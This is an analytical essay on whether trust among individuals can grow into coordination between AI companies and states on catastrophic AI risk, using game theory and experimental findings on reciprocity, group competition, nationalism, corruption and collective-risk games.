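# Can cooperation between individuals grow into coordination between AI companies and states on catastrophic risks?

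## What would it mean for cooperation to scale up?

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to people across the whole world, up to human extinction. Nuclear war and pandemics are familiar examples, and Yang and Sandberg (2023) list powerful AI that does not share human values alongside them in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*. Reducing such a risk usually takes restraint by several companies or governments at once. Fairly few people could arrange that restraint, and many of them know one another. A common hope is therefore that trust between them can grow into coordination between AI companies and between states.

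Cooperation means acting for a joint benefit despite some loss or risk to oneself. Coordination means bringing several actors' choices into line, whether by trust, agreement or enforcement. A state that keeps a treaty only because inspectors would catch a breach is coordinating with its rivals without trusting them much. Trust is a belief that another party will cooperate, strong enough that one accepts being vulnerable to its choice. This is close to a 1998 definition by Denise Rousseau and colleagues, which also rests on accepting vulnerability and which Psych Safety's *Not So Different After All* describes as widely adopted. The actors fall into three levels: persons, organisations and states.

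One capable actor can avert some dangers for everyone, as when a single rich country deflects an asteroid. Eradicating smallpox required every country to eliminate the virus, because if one still had it, all the others would have had to keep vaccinating. AI may resemble smallpox. If one uncontrolled system could do worldwide harm, the least careful developer capable of building it determines the risk for everyone.

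Competition makes carelessness more likely. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) starts from the pressure that customers, lawsuits and regulators ordinarily put on companies to make safe products. All three put less pressure on AI companies. Customers cannot judge the safety of a complex system, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and courts cannot punish a company for an accident that destroys the courts. If one company cuts its safety work to move faster, it improves its expected place in the race and worsens its rivals' places, so they have a reason to cut too. The companies may end up in roughly the positions they started in, with all of their systems more dangerous. Askell and her co-authors assume that whoever comes first gains at least a moderate advantage, though they concede that latecomers do better in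 many industries.

### The argument in four steps

The hope that cooperation will scale up rests on four claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

1. People who work on a risk can cooperate across rival organisations.
2. Their cooperation changes what their organisations do.
3. It changes what states do.
4. The result is strong enough, and comes soon enough, for the risk in question.

Cooperation between individuals does not by itself show that companies or states will cooperate. Assuming that a whole has the properties of its parts is called the fallacy of composition. Every researcher at two rival companies might prefer to go slowly while both companies race, because investors expect growth and each management expects the other to press on. Some properties do pass from parts to wholes, so cooperation may still scale up, but we would need to show how. Nor does a race between two companies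 show that anyone who works at them wants one. Research on small groups gives a further reason for care, since Yang and Sandberg report a consensus that the way members interact matters more to a group's performance than the skill of each member.

People who share the hope also mean different things by it. They may think personal cooperation is enough, so that once the right people agree, coordination between companies and states will follow. They may think it is necessary, so that no treaty or rule will work without it. Or they may think only that it helps, by making good outcomes more likely or bringing them about sooner.

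Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, comes close to the sufficiency claim in *An easy coordination problem?* (2026). She points out that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all describe AI as a huge danger while racing to build it. If these four talked and decided on a mutual pause, she asks, would it really not happen? Could they not win over the other people they needed, and work out verification and policing? Those other people include the leader of China, and she asks whether the obstacle there is that he refuses to talk, is beyond reason and incentives, or wants nothing that the four have.

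The post is short and consists mostly of questions, which are fair because people often say "arms race" without spelling out the explanation. But much depends on the condition that the four decide to pause. Grace assumes that each could then get his company to follow, and a chief executive who gives up a lead may lose the investors, or the job, before the pause begins. She does leave room for verification, so even this version of the claim requires more than goodwill.

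The claim that cooperation requires trust has a longer history in the study of international relations. The political scientist Andrew Kydd holds that states need some form of trust in order to cooperate. E-International Relations' *Does Cooperation at the International Level Require Trust?* contrasts his view with that of the Israeli politician Ehud Barak, who rejects the claim and holds that leaders protect their states' interests at any cost and reach agreement by respecting the interests of both sides. The disagreement is partly about the meaning of "trust". Kydd means the belief that the other side is willing to return cooperation, and a negotiator who expects a rival to keep a bargain because it suits the rival already holds something very like that belief. The remaining dispute is over where the belief has to come from. It can come from personal acquaintance or from inspection, so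 trust could be necessary even if friendship between leaders or scientists is not.

The weakest claim is the easiest to support. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, draws on games in which players act out an AI race. It concludes that the best chances lie in recognising the problem early, building trust over years, and eventually signing treaties with robust verification. In that sequence, trust makes it easier to agree on rules later. However, simulated races are thin evidence about real ones, and the years needed to build trust are a problem for the fourth step if the technology moves faster than that.

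### Two games

How far trust can support cooperation depends on what each party would gain by betraying that trust. Game theorists distinguish two situations, and much of the disagreement about AI is about which one applies.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by defecting whatever the others do, although all would gain if everyone cooperated. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation devised the game around 1950, and Albert Tucker added the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), only the order of the payoffs matters. From best to worst, the outcomes for each party are defecting alone, joint cooperation, joint defection, and cooperating alone.

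An assurance game differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in that joint cooperation beats defecting alone, so each party prefers to cooperate if, and only if, it expects the others to do so. It is also called the stag hunt, after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer together but may each leave to chase a passing hare. The table gives one party's payoffs in both games. The prisoner's dilemma payoffs come from Skyrms (2001), *The Stag Hunt*.

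| What the two parties do | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 4 |
| I cooperate, the other defects | 1 | 0 |
| I defect, the other cooperates | 4 | 3 |
| Both defect | 2 | 2 |

In the left-hand column, trust doesn't help, because even if I am certain that the other party will cooperate, I get 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. In the right-hand column, my choice depends on the probability *p* that I assign to the other party cooperating. Cooperating brings me 4*p* on average, since I get nothing if the other party defects. Defecting brings 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which equals 2 + *p*. Cooperating is therefore better when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, that is, when *p* is above 2/3. This is how strong trust must be to count as "strong enough" in the definition. A party that thinks the other is as likely to cooperate as not will defect, even though it would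 much prefer that both cooperate and bears the other no ill will.

Repeating the prisoner's dilemma can turn it into an assurance game, where defection is no longer certain but cooperation depends on trust. Skyrms takes the prisoner's dilemma in the left-hand column of the table and has the same two parties play it repeatedly, with a 60% chance of another round each time. Each party can either always defect, or cooperate until the other defects and then always defect. On average over the whole series, two conditional cooperators earn 7.5 each, while someone who exploits a conditional cooperator earns only 7. Two constant defectors earn 5 each, and a conditional cooperator who meets a defector earns 4. These are the payoffs of an assurance game, and its threshold is again 2/3.

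With these payoffs, though, this kind of cooperation works only if the chance of another round is above one half. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid AI progress could make the contest more like a single round, in which nobody has time to reward good conduct or punish bad.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), reporting on a petition by AI company staff, uses the more pessimistic label for the situation of AI companies and states: everyone may be safer if all slow down, but a company or country that slows alone risks defeat. That description fits an assurance game equally well, because slowing alone is bad in both games. The situation is a prisoner's dilemma only if a party would keep racing even when it was sure that the others had slowed.

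Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a state in that position would slow down too. The usual case for racing to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability in nearly every task, assumes that it would give the winner a decisive military advantage. On that assumption, they argue, a race invites attack by frightened rivals, and losing control of the system would be ruinous for the winner as well. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone. By the same arithmetic as before, holding back is the better choice if the other side is more than about 11% likely to do the same.

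Much depends on the figure for racing alone. A government confident that it could control the system and use it to dominate its rivals might set that figure at 12 instead of 2, which would bring back the prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman also show how fear can drive a state that sees the danger clearly. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds the system and a 20% chance that China will build it if America does not, and regards Chinese supremacy as just as bad as losing control. Building is then the smaller risk. An American estimate for China below 10% would reverse the choice, even if neither state felt more goodwill toward the other.

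*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to pause or race, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The game they face depends on the size of the leader's lead, the value of winning, uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, and how bad the states think losing control would be. If they think it would be bad enough, both pause out of self-interest. If they fear it less than a rival's victory, a race is the only stable result, which is most likely when the two are nearly level. In some cases between these extremes, the leader would pause but the laggard would race to catch up. In others, both want a joint pause but fear being cheated, and only there does diplomatic trust decide the outcome. Scientists could still matter in the other cases by persuading a government to change its estimate of the danger, which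 doesn't require trust between rivals.

### More parties, more trust

Suppose there are four parties instead of two, all must cooperate for the effort to succeed, and the payoffs of the assurance game stay the same: 4 if everyone cooperates, 0 for cooperating when anyone else defects, 3 for being the only defector, and 2 for defecting along with at least one other. Cooperating is then the better choice for each party only if the probability that all three others cooperate is above 2/3. If each of the others cooperates independently with probability *p*, then *p* × *p* × *p* must be above 2/3, so *p* must be above about 87%. Three partners who are each 67% reliable will all cooperate only about 30% of the time.

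| Parties who must all cooperate | Reliability needed from each of the others |
|---|---|
| 2 | 67% |
| 4 | 87% |
| 5 | 90% |
| 10 | 96% |
| 1,000 | 99.96% |

David Hume wrote in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow because each easily knows the other's mind, but that a thousand people never could. Skyrms describes a problem of trust that is "multiplied" when everyone must take part. The builders of the most advanced AI are much closer in number to two than to a thousand, which is a point in favour of optimists like Grace. Her four chief executives and the leader of China make five parties, and on these payoffs each would have to think every one of the others 90% reliable.

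Cooperation depends on whether the actors are individuals, companies or states, as well as on how many there are. If a chief executive is 95% sure that a rival chief executive means to keep a promise, and 80% sure that the rival can make their company keep it, the rival's company is 76% reliable. That is enough for a pact between two companies but too little for a pact among four. Getting to know the rival better can raise only the chief executive's confidence in the rival's intentions.

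Size also makes cooperation harder in a prisoner's dilemma because each player gets back less of what they contribute. In the many-player version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, a contribution to a common pot grows by some factor and everyone shares the result equally. If contributions triple, a player gets back 75% of their own contribution in a group of four, but only 3% in a group of a hundred.

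These thresholds depend on the payoffs. Askell and colleagues list four things besides trust that favour cooperation: larger gains from joint cooperation, smaller losses for a lone cooperator, smaller gains for a lone defector, and heavier losses when everybody defects. A penalty that cut the lone defector's payoff from 3 to 1 would lower the threshold from 67% to 40% for two parties and from 87% to 74% for four. Trust and incentives also reinforce each other, since a party with less to gain by cheating is easier to believe.

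The assumption of independence can also fail, sometimes in ways that help cooperation. If four companies respond to the same event or follow the same respected figure, they may move together, and the requirement drops back towards 67%. Not every party always has to join, either. One that is far behind the frontier can stay out for a while without undermining a pause among the leaders. Yang and Sandberg object more broadly that such models usually fix the players and the rules in advance, while people change both as they go along. Skyrms acknowledges a related limit of rational choice theory. The theory implies that hunters who expect desertion should go after the hare, but it doesn't explain how they might come to expect anything else.

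## Does cooperation in small groups add up?

People can come to expect cooperation because they have received it before. Hunters who have brought down many deer together have reason to expect the next hunt to go well, and each has a reason not to spoil it. Biologists call this direct reciprocity, in which I help you because you may help me later. In 2006 the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak reduced the many explanations of how cooperation evolves to five mechanisms. *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes* (Ito and Tanimoto, 2018) later built on his scheme. Besides direct reciprocity, the five include indirect reciprocity, which works through reputation, so that I help you because others will hear of it. The remaining three depend on kinship, on staying among the same few neighbours, or on whole groups displacing one another, so they are less useful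 to rival companies and states.

Nowak's condition for direct reciprocity comes from comparing what someone gains by helping and by never helping. Suppose that the helper loses *c* and the other party gains a larger benefit *b*, and that after each exchange the two meet again with probability *w*. They then meet 1/(1 − *w*) times on average, so two people who each help until the other fails to will gain an average of (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) each. Someone who never helps gains *b* from such a partner once and nothing afterwards. Helping gains more if (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) > *b*, which simplifies to *w* > *c*/*b*. In Skyrms's repeated prisoner's dilemma, the helper lost 1 and the other party gained 2, so the chance of another round had to be above one half. If the other party gains 3, any chance above one third is enough.

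For indirect reciprocity, let *q* be the chance of knowing a partner's reputation, and suppose that people help anyone they don't know to be a defector. Among such people, a helper gets *b* − *c* per encounter, while a defector gets *b* from anyone who doesn't know its reputation, or *b*(1 − *q*) on average. Helping is therefore the better strategy if *q* > *c*/*b*, the same condition as before with reputation in place of a future meeting. Trust is still needed because both conditions apply only once helping is common, so reciprocity can keep cooperation going but cannot start it.

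The two probabilities differ between persons, organisations and states. Researchers in a small field may meet for decades. States last longer still, but the leaders who make promises on their behalf leave office, so a promise between two presidents may not last nearly as long as their countries. As for reputation, colleagues soon learn whether a researcher shares credit fairly, but outsiders can hardly see whether a company skipped a safety test, so *q* is low for companies on the conduct that matters most here.

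Reputation also needs a common standard. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) divides a social norm into a rule for treating people according to their reputations and a rule for updating those reputations. Suppose a company leaves a safety pact because a rival has cheated. Some observers will think the company deserted the pact, while others will think it was enforcing it. If they cannot agree, the next partner can no longer learn much from the company's reputation. Small groups have an advantage here. *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* (Righi and Takács, 2018) found in network simulations that reputation passed among three parties who all know one another supported cooperation better than information that could come from anyone.

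### Why reciprocity weakens in larger groups

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed mathematically in 1988 that reciprocity becomes much harder to sustain as groups grow. In a pair, one person can withhold help from a partner who cheats, but when many people contribute to something they all share, withholding help hurts the loyal members as much as the cheat. A rule of stopping at the first defection is also fragile. Even if each member has only a 1% chance of defecting by mistake in any round, a group of a hundred gets through the round without a defection just 37% of the time. Members can agree to overlook a few defections, but then each has an incentive to be one of the few who defect.

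Groups can punish free riders directly. *Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions* (Muthukrishna, 2018) explains why this works in a village but scales badly. Punishing someone takes time and uses up goodwill, so as a group grows, people prefer to leave the job to somebody else. Those who are punished may also take revenge. Large societies deal with both problems by taxing everyone to fund an authority that punishes, such as police and courts, but states have no comparable authority above them.

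The leading AI developers are few enough to avoid the worst of this. But each developer is itself a group, and experiments suggest that groups behave differently toward each other than individuals do.

### Groups compete harder than individuals

Psychologists have often compared how individuals and small teams play the prisoner's dilemma. Teams usually defect more, a result known as the interindividual-intergroup discontinuity effect. In *Beyond the Group Mind*, Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues (2003) reviewed 130 comparisons and found that relations between groups were generally more competitive than relations between individuals. The gap was larger when team members decided jointly, when participants could communicate freely, and when the conflict of interest was severe. It was also larger when the other side chose freely or always cooperated than when the experimenters had it answer each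 move in kind.

*Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition* (Wildschut and Insko, 2025) reproduced the effect with 398 students, a larger sample than in all but one of the 48 experiments behind the 2003 review. The experimenters told some students that they would play one round against another person. They told the rest that they belonged to a team of about ten, whose majority vote would decide its move against another team. Everyone chose alone, without meeting any teammates. Those who believed they were acting for a team made the competitive choice 74% of the time, compared with 63% for the others, a difference that was only just statistically significant. The difference was wider among players with equal power, at 69% compared with 43%.

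When one side had more control over the outcomes, both sides competed more. The stronger players competed 80% of the time and the weaker ones 65%, compared with 57% among equals. Wildschut and Insko attribute the stronger players' behavior mainly to a greater wish to win, since they were no more fearful than the weaker players. If the pattern carried over to AI, the leading company or country would be the least willing to cooperate. In some cases of Roussel and colleagues' model of two states, however, the leader would pause and the laggard would not.

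Several causes probably work together. Teams distrust each other more than individuals do, and a player who expects to be cheated has reason to cheat first. Teammates can also encourage one another's greed, or avoid blame because nobody can trace the team's decision to them. Members may feel that they owe it to the team to compete, and selfishness is easier to justify when it benefits friends. A chief executive who would be ashamed to break a promise for personal gain might break it out of a sense of duty to several thousand employees.

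How a group combines its members' wishes also matters. *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism* (Wildschut, van Horen and Hart, 2015) describes an experiment by Morgan and Tindale in which students in teams of three first stated their own preferences and then discussed what the team should do. Teams competed 91% of the time when two of the three members wanted to compete, but cooperated only 48% of the time when two wanted to cooperate. When all three wanted the same thing, the team almost always did it.

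We can use those figures to estimate roughly whether cooperative people make cooperative groups. This assumes that people are assigned to teams at random and that unanimous teams always stick to their preference. The table compares a simple majority vote with the kind of discussion Morgan and Tindale observed.

| Individuals who prefer to cooperate | Teams of three that cooperate after a majority vote | Teams of three that cooperate after discussion |
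|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 34% |
| 70% | 78% | 57% |
| 80% | 90% | 70% |
| 90% | 97% | 85% |

If most people are willing to cooperate, teams that decide by majority vote would cooperate more often than individuals, so grouping people need not make them more competitive. But discussion made teams more competitive, presumably because the member who argued for competing could appeal to the team's interest. With 70% of individuals willing to cooperate, two individuals would both cooperate 49% of the time, while two teams would both cooperate only 33% of the time.

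The 2015 experiment tested whether people compete more when they must explain themselves to their own side. In it, 236 female students sat in separate cubicles, and each talked with an opponent by video for a minute before choosing whether to compete. Half expected to meet the people on their side of the room afterwards and discuss their choices. Among those in teams, competitive choices rose from 26% when decisions stayed private to 50% when teammates would hear of them. Among those who played for themselves, the figures were not clearly different, at 17% and 14%. Many team members believed their teammates wanted them to compete, but this belief was associated with competitive play only when they expected to face those teammates. Earlier bargaining research reviewed in the same paper found that negotiators who answer to a constituency concede less and reach agreement less often.

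This counts against the hope that cooperation scales up, because nearly everyone who would have to reach an agreement between companies or states answers to someone on their own side. A researcher chatting with a friend at a rival company is in something like the private condition, but would be in the public one when negotiating on the company's behalf.

Groups differ from individuals in more than their competitive instincts. Kugler, Kausel and Kocher (2012), in *Are Groups more Rational than Individuals?*, reviewed 25 years of experiments and concluded that groups come closer than individuals to the rational, selfish player of game theory. Playing this way hurts cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma but can help when the best course for each side is also the best for both. In one study they describe, teams playing six coordination games coordinated much more efficiently than individuals and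 earned more. In another, groups managed a resource with more foresight than individuals did when each had sole use of it, but groups competed harder when the resource was shared.

The evidence on assurance games is mixed. Garza, Becker and Kugler compared the prisoner's dilemma with the stag hunt, an assurance game where only fear gives a reason to defect, and with the game of chicken, where only greed does. Groups were more competitive than individuals in all three, most of all in the prisoner's dilemma, where both motives are present. So companies may not cooperate as readily as their staff would, even if every company preferred a joint pause. Still, a management team that worked through the payoffs might see the case for a pause more clearly than one impulsive executive.

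### Favouring compatriots

People cooperate more with compatriots than with foreigners even when they play only for themselves. *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (Romano, Sutter and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment from December 2018 in which 18,411 people each made twelve decisions in a prisoner's dilemma. For each decision, a participant received ten units, each worth two and a half minutes' pay at the average wage in their country, and chose how many to give to a new partner. The experimenters doubled whatever the participant gave, and the partner faced the same choice. Each partner was a compatriot, a foreigner or someone whose nationality was not stated.

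In all 42 nations, people gave more to compatriots than to others, and the difference was statistically significant in 39. The average difference was small, at 0.22 standard deviations. If giving followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen gift to a compatriot would be larger than a randomly chosen gift to someone else about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no favouritism. The difference was 0.23 standard deviations in the United States, close to the average, and 0.38 in China, among the highest.

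Participants favoured compatriots about as strongly in private as when they expected the researchers to publish their choices, which counts against the idea that people do this mainly to look good at home. They did it more to help their own side than to harm outsiders. Neither the rule of law nor the quality of government explained the differences between countries, so good domestic institutions may do little to remove favouritism. Most participants played for imaginary money, but the researchers paid real money to some in Brazil, India and Poland and found no difference in favouritism.

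Favouritism varied far more within countries than between them, and was slightly weaker among people with more education. An international circle of scientists might therefore care less about borders than their fellow citizens do. Nancy Buchan and colleagues reported in 2009 that, in an experiment in six countries, people more involved in global networks gave more to a pool shared with participants abroad. This correlation could arise because contact widens people's sense of "us", or because people who already have that wider sense seek out foreign contacts.

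Unlike governments, these participants had no army or voters to consider when deciding how much of an imaginary 25 minutes' pay to give a foreigner. The modest size of the bias suggests that ordinary people's feelings about foreigners are a fairly small obstacle to agreement between governments, and that the incentives of those who govern are a larger one.

### When cooperation at one level does damage at another

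Cooperation among a few people can damage cooperation among many, which is a stronger objection than the worry that it fails to carry over to larger groups. Muthukrishna describes corruption this way. A leader who gives a daughter a government contract is cooperating with family, and a manager who hires a friend is cooperating with the friend. Both undermine the larger system in which strangers rely on contracts and jobs going to the most suitable candidate. By Nowak's conditions, the smaller kind of cooperation is also easier to sustain, because relatives and friends meet again and know each other's reputations.

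Muthukrishna tested how easily this happens in a 2017 experiment with Patrick Francois, Shayan Pourahmadi and Joseph Henrich. They had 274 people in Canada play a game in groups of four to seven. Each round, every player received ten points to keep or put into a common pool. Each point in the pool gave every member 0.3 points in some groups and 0.6 in others, which made the game a many-player prisoner's dilemma. A new leader, chosen at random each round, could spend tax points to punish players who gave too little. For every tax point spent, weak leaders could take away one point and strong leaders three.

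The experimenters then added one option, which let players pass points to the leader. The leader could respond to each player by accepting the payment, punishing the player or doing nothing. The instructions never used the word "bribe". Average contributions to the pool fell by 25%, or 1.4 points per player per round.

The result makes sense because a leader gets a whole point from each point given as a bribe, but only 0.3 or 0.6 of a point from each point put in the pool. The odds of taking a bribe were about twice as high for strong leaders as for weak ones. Without bribery, stronger leaders raised contributions when the pool's return was low, but with bribery they lowered them.

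Transparency, the usual remedy, had uneven results. When leaders were strong and the pool paid well, showing everyone what the leaders did recovered a little over half of the loss. When leaders were weak and the pool paid poorly, full transparency made no difference, and showing only how much the leaders contributed reduced contributions further. Players could see that their leaders were giving little, and few people want to be the only honest one. Publishing AI companies' spending on safety could likewise reduce that spending if it showed that no company spends much and none is penalized for it.

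The experiment fits the idea of bribery as cooperation less well than the nepotism examples do. A player who pays a leader with the power to punish may be giving in to a threat, which is closer to extortion than to friendship. The researchers predicted that nobody would offer a bribe unless leaders punished those who didn't. They also urge great caution in applying the results outside the laboratory. Still, the game shows that an institution built to support cooperation in a large group can fail as soon as its leader can make private deals, even among people who were following the rules a round earlier.

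Organisations can also collude, cooperating at other people's expense. Companies that fix prices trust one another, keep their promises and punish cheats, all to the detriment of their customers, so outsiders may suspect that a pact between AI companies is a cartel. Friendships between people at different organisations can also cause harm. Suppose an outside evaluator softens a report on a dangerous model to spare a former colleague. The two have cooperated, at some risk to the evaluator's reputation, and everyone else is less safe. The same trust might instead have led the colleague to admit the fault early. To tell good cooperation from bad, we have to ask who is harmed or put at risk and whether those people had any say.

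Rivalry with another group can also increase cooperation within a group. *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition* reports a pilot experiment in which participants could contribute their money to their group's account. When their group was competing with another, 70% contributed, compared with 36% to 38%, depending on the payoffs, in groups without a rival. The samples were small, about thirty people per condition, but the result replicated an earlier one. Employees of an AI company who work nights for one another and for the mission may therefore be motivated partly by the race against other companies, and a government can use rivalry with other countries in much the same way when it appeals to patriotism. Warm relations inside an AI company are therefore weak evidence that it will cooperate with anyone outside.

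### What can narrow the gap

The same research suggests that one way to make groups behave better is to deal with them repeatedly and reciprocate. The 2003 review by Wildschut and colleagues found a smaller gap between groups and individuals when the opponent reciprocated than when it always cooperated, so unconditional cooperation was the worse policy with groups. A company that wants its rivals to hold back would do better to match their restraint and respond to their breaches than to rely on setting a good example.

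Contact between members of different groups also helps. *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp* cites a 2006 review of more than 500 studies, which found that contact generally reduces prejudice. According to the classic account, contact should work much better when law or custom supports it and when people come to see that they share interests. Joint work on a safety problem, approved by both employers, meets those conditions better than a conference dinner does. But people who like members of another group may still be unwilling to restrain their own group for their sake, and most AI researchers at rival companies have little prejudice against each other to overcome.

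Making decision-makers answer to more than their own side may do more. In the 2015 experiment, people competed more when they had to face their teammates. But *The role of identifiability in the reduction of interindividual-intergroup discontinuity* (1995) reports that group members made fewer competitive choices when they expected the opposing group to see how each of them had voted. A director who had to explain a decision both to shareholders and to a body that included rival companies and the public would feel pressure both to compete and to cooperate, although the company could still remove a director whose loyalties seemed divided.

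Culture may affect how negotiators respond to pressure from home. Wildschut and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Gelfand and Realo in which accountability made negotiators with individualist values more competitive and those with collectivist values more cooperative. The negotiation in that study allowed both sides to gain in some respects, which a prisoner's dilemma does not, so the difference could come from the task. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that American and Chinese negotiators would respond alike to the people watching them.

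Reputation could also reach further than personal acquaintance if business partners acted on it. Kristian Ronn, who wrote *The Darwinian Trap*, considers direct reciprocity too limited for worldwide cooperation and proposes public scores for how much good or harm a company is likely to do. A company that did business with a low-scoring one would lower its own score. A chip maker might then refuse to supply a reckless AI developer for fear of losing its own suppliers and investors. The scores would raise *q* in Nowak's condition, but the proposal depends on a few powerful buyers or funders caring about them first, and Ronn suggests pension funds. Each fund would also be tempted to let others bear the cost of refusing to deal with low-scoring companies, and peer punishment has the same problem in large groups.

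### From students to companies and states

Most participants in these experiments were university students, and they often played only once, for a few pounds or dollars. In the 2025 experiment, they had never met the team they were supposedly playing for. A company, by contrast, has contracts, lawyers and a history with its rivals, and its leaders hold their posts partly because they are good at judging other people's intentions.

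Some of these differences make competition more likely, and others make it less likely. Companies and governments make joint decisions after long discussion, their conflicts of interest can be severe, and their representatives answer to investors or voters. All three increased competition in the laboratory. But companies and states also usually expect to meet again and can respond to what the other side did last time, which reduced competition in the experiments. Experience also shapes behaviour in ways that a sample of students cannot capture. In the bribery experiment, people who had grown up in more corrupt countries were somewhat more willing to take bribes, but the Canadian-born children of immigrants from such countries were less willing.

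I therefore trust the direction of the group effect more than its size. It has appeared in Britain, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, and in tasks as different as choosing from a table of payoffs and trading folded paper. That is enough to reject the assumption that organisations will be as cooperative as the people in them, but not enough to predict that two particular companies will defect, let alone how often. The games also differ from a global catastrophe in an important way, because in nearly all of them the worst result for a defector was a disappointing payment, whereas the companies in a reckless AI race could lose everything they already have.

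## Does a shared threat make cooperation easier?

A danger to everyone should make cooperation easier, because anyone who holds back risks being harmed along with everyone else. Researchers test this idea with the collective-risk game, in which a group whose contributions fall short of a target may lose whatever it has left, with a set probability. The evolutionary biologist Manfred Milinski and his colleagues introduced the game in 2008 as a small-scale model of dangerous climate change.

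*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes an experiment in which researchers put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120, the players kept whatever they had not paid in, and the researchers spent the account on a newspaper advertisement about the climate. If it fell short, the players lost all their remaining money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the group.

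A player who gave a fair share of €2 a round contributed €20 in all and had €20 left. A player who gave nothing in a group that missed the target kept €40 if disaster did not strike, so the average payoff was €4, €20 or €36 when the chance of disaster was 90%, 50% or 10%.

| Chance of losing everything if the group misses the target | Left on average after giving nothing | Left after a fair share if the group succeeds | Groups that reached the target |
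|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

The players behaved roughly as the arithmetic suggests, except that half of the groups failed even when the chance of loss was 90%, where giving requires little trust in the others. Suppose a player must choose at the outset between giving a fair share and giving nothing, and the group cannot succeed without that player. Giving leaves the player with €20 if the others do their part and €2 on average if they don't, while giving nothing leaves €4 on average. Giving is therefore better if the others are more than about 11% likely to do their part. For a chance of loss *r*, this threshold is (1 − *r*)/*r*. It rises to two-thirds when *r* is 60%, and when *r* is 50%, giving is no better than keeping the money even if the others are certain to do their part.

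Groups probably fail because they can sometimes reach the target without a particular player. Five people who give €24 each also raise €120, and the sixth then keeps the full €40. So the shared danger gives everyone a reason to want the target met, but also a reason to wait for others to meet it. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) notes that in evolutionary simulations of this game, players who hold back outcompete those who pay a fair share every round.

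Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing the impact of costly punishment and group size*, found the same pattern outside Europe, in a similar game with students in Wenzhou, China. With a 50% chance of loss and no fines for free riders, one in ten five-person groups reached the target, the same rate as in Milinski's experiment. Larger groups did worse. Members needed to give an average of 10 units each to reach the target, but they gave 7.6 in pairs, 4.8 in groups of five and 4.0 in groups of ten.

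Milinski's players could not talk to one another. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), groups of six could propose a common target and announce how much each member meant to give, though neither was binding. Groups that missed the target lost 90% of their remaining money for certain, the same average loss as a 90% chance of losing all of it. Nine of the ten groups that knew the target reached it. This gives some reason to hope that a few people can avert a catastrophe by talking, as long as they know what they have to do.

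### When nobody knows where the danger begins

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) compared uncertainty about how bad a disaster would be with uncertainty about what would trigger it. They put 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 chips, the first ten at 10 cents each and the next ten at €1 each, and every chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips in total, every member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

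When groups knew both the size of the loss and the number of chips required to prevent it, eight of ten avoided the loss. When the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups avoided it. But when the number of chips required could be anything from 100 to 200, nine groups bought too few to have any chance of preventing the loss, and the tenth reduced its probability only to 93%. On average, these ten groups pledged about 158 chips and bought 77.

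The collapse occurs because another chip returns less to its buyer than it costs. Not knowing the target matters much more than not knowing the size of the loss, which still averages €15. If the target is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of 100 chips, another chip within that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to the buyer, who also receives 5 cents for the chip, for a total gain of 20 cents on €1 spent. The same chip is worth €2 to the ten members together. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each member does better by not buying even though the group gains from every purchase.

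Each chip matters more when the range is narrower. By the same calculation, an individual gains from buying one only if the range is narrower than 15/(1 − 0.05), or about 16 chips. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this prediction with five ranges and ten groups per range.

| Chips required | Worth of one more €1 chip to its buyer | Groups that made themselves safe | Members who gave at least what they pledged |
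|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 if it completes the target | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The last column matters most for whether trust can scale up. The students came from the same university and made their pledges in the same way, yet almost all of them kept their word in one version of the game and few did in another. In questionnaires after the 2012 experiment, students who knew the target said they trusted the others more because they could see that the others had a strong incentive to be trustworthy. Even this trust was fragile, since both groups that failed with a known target did so because a single member gave much less than promised.

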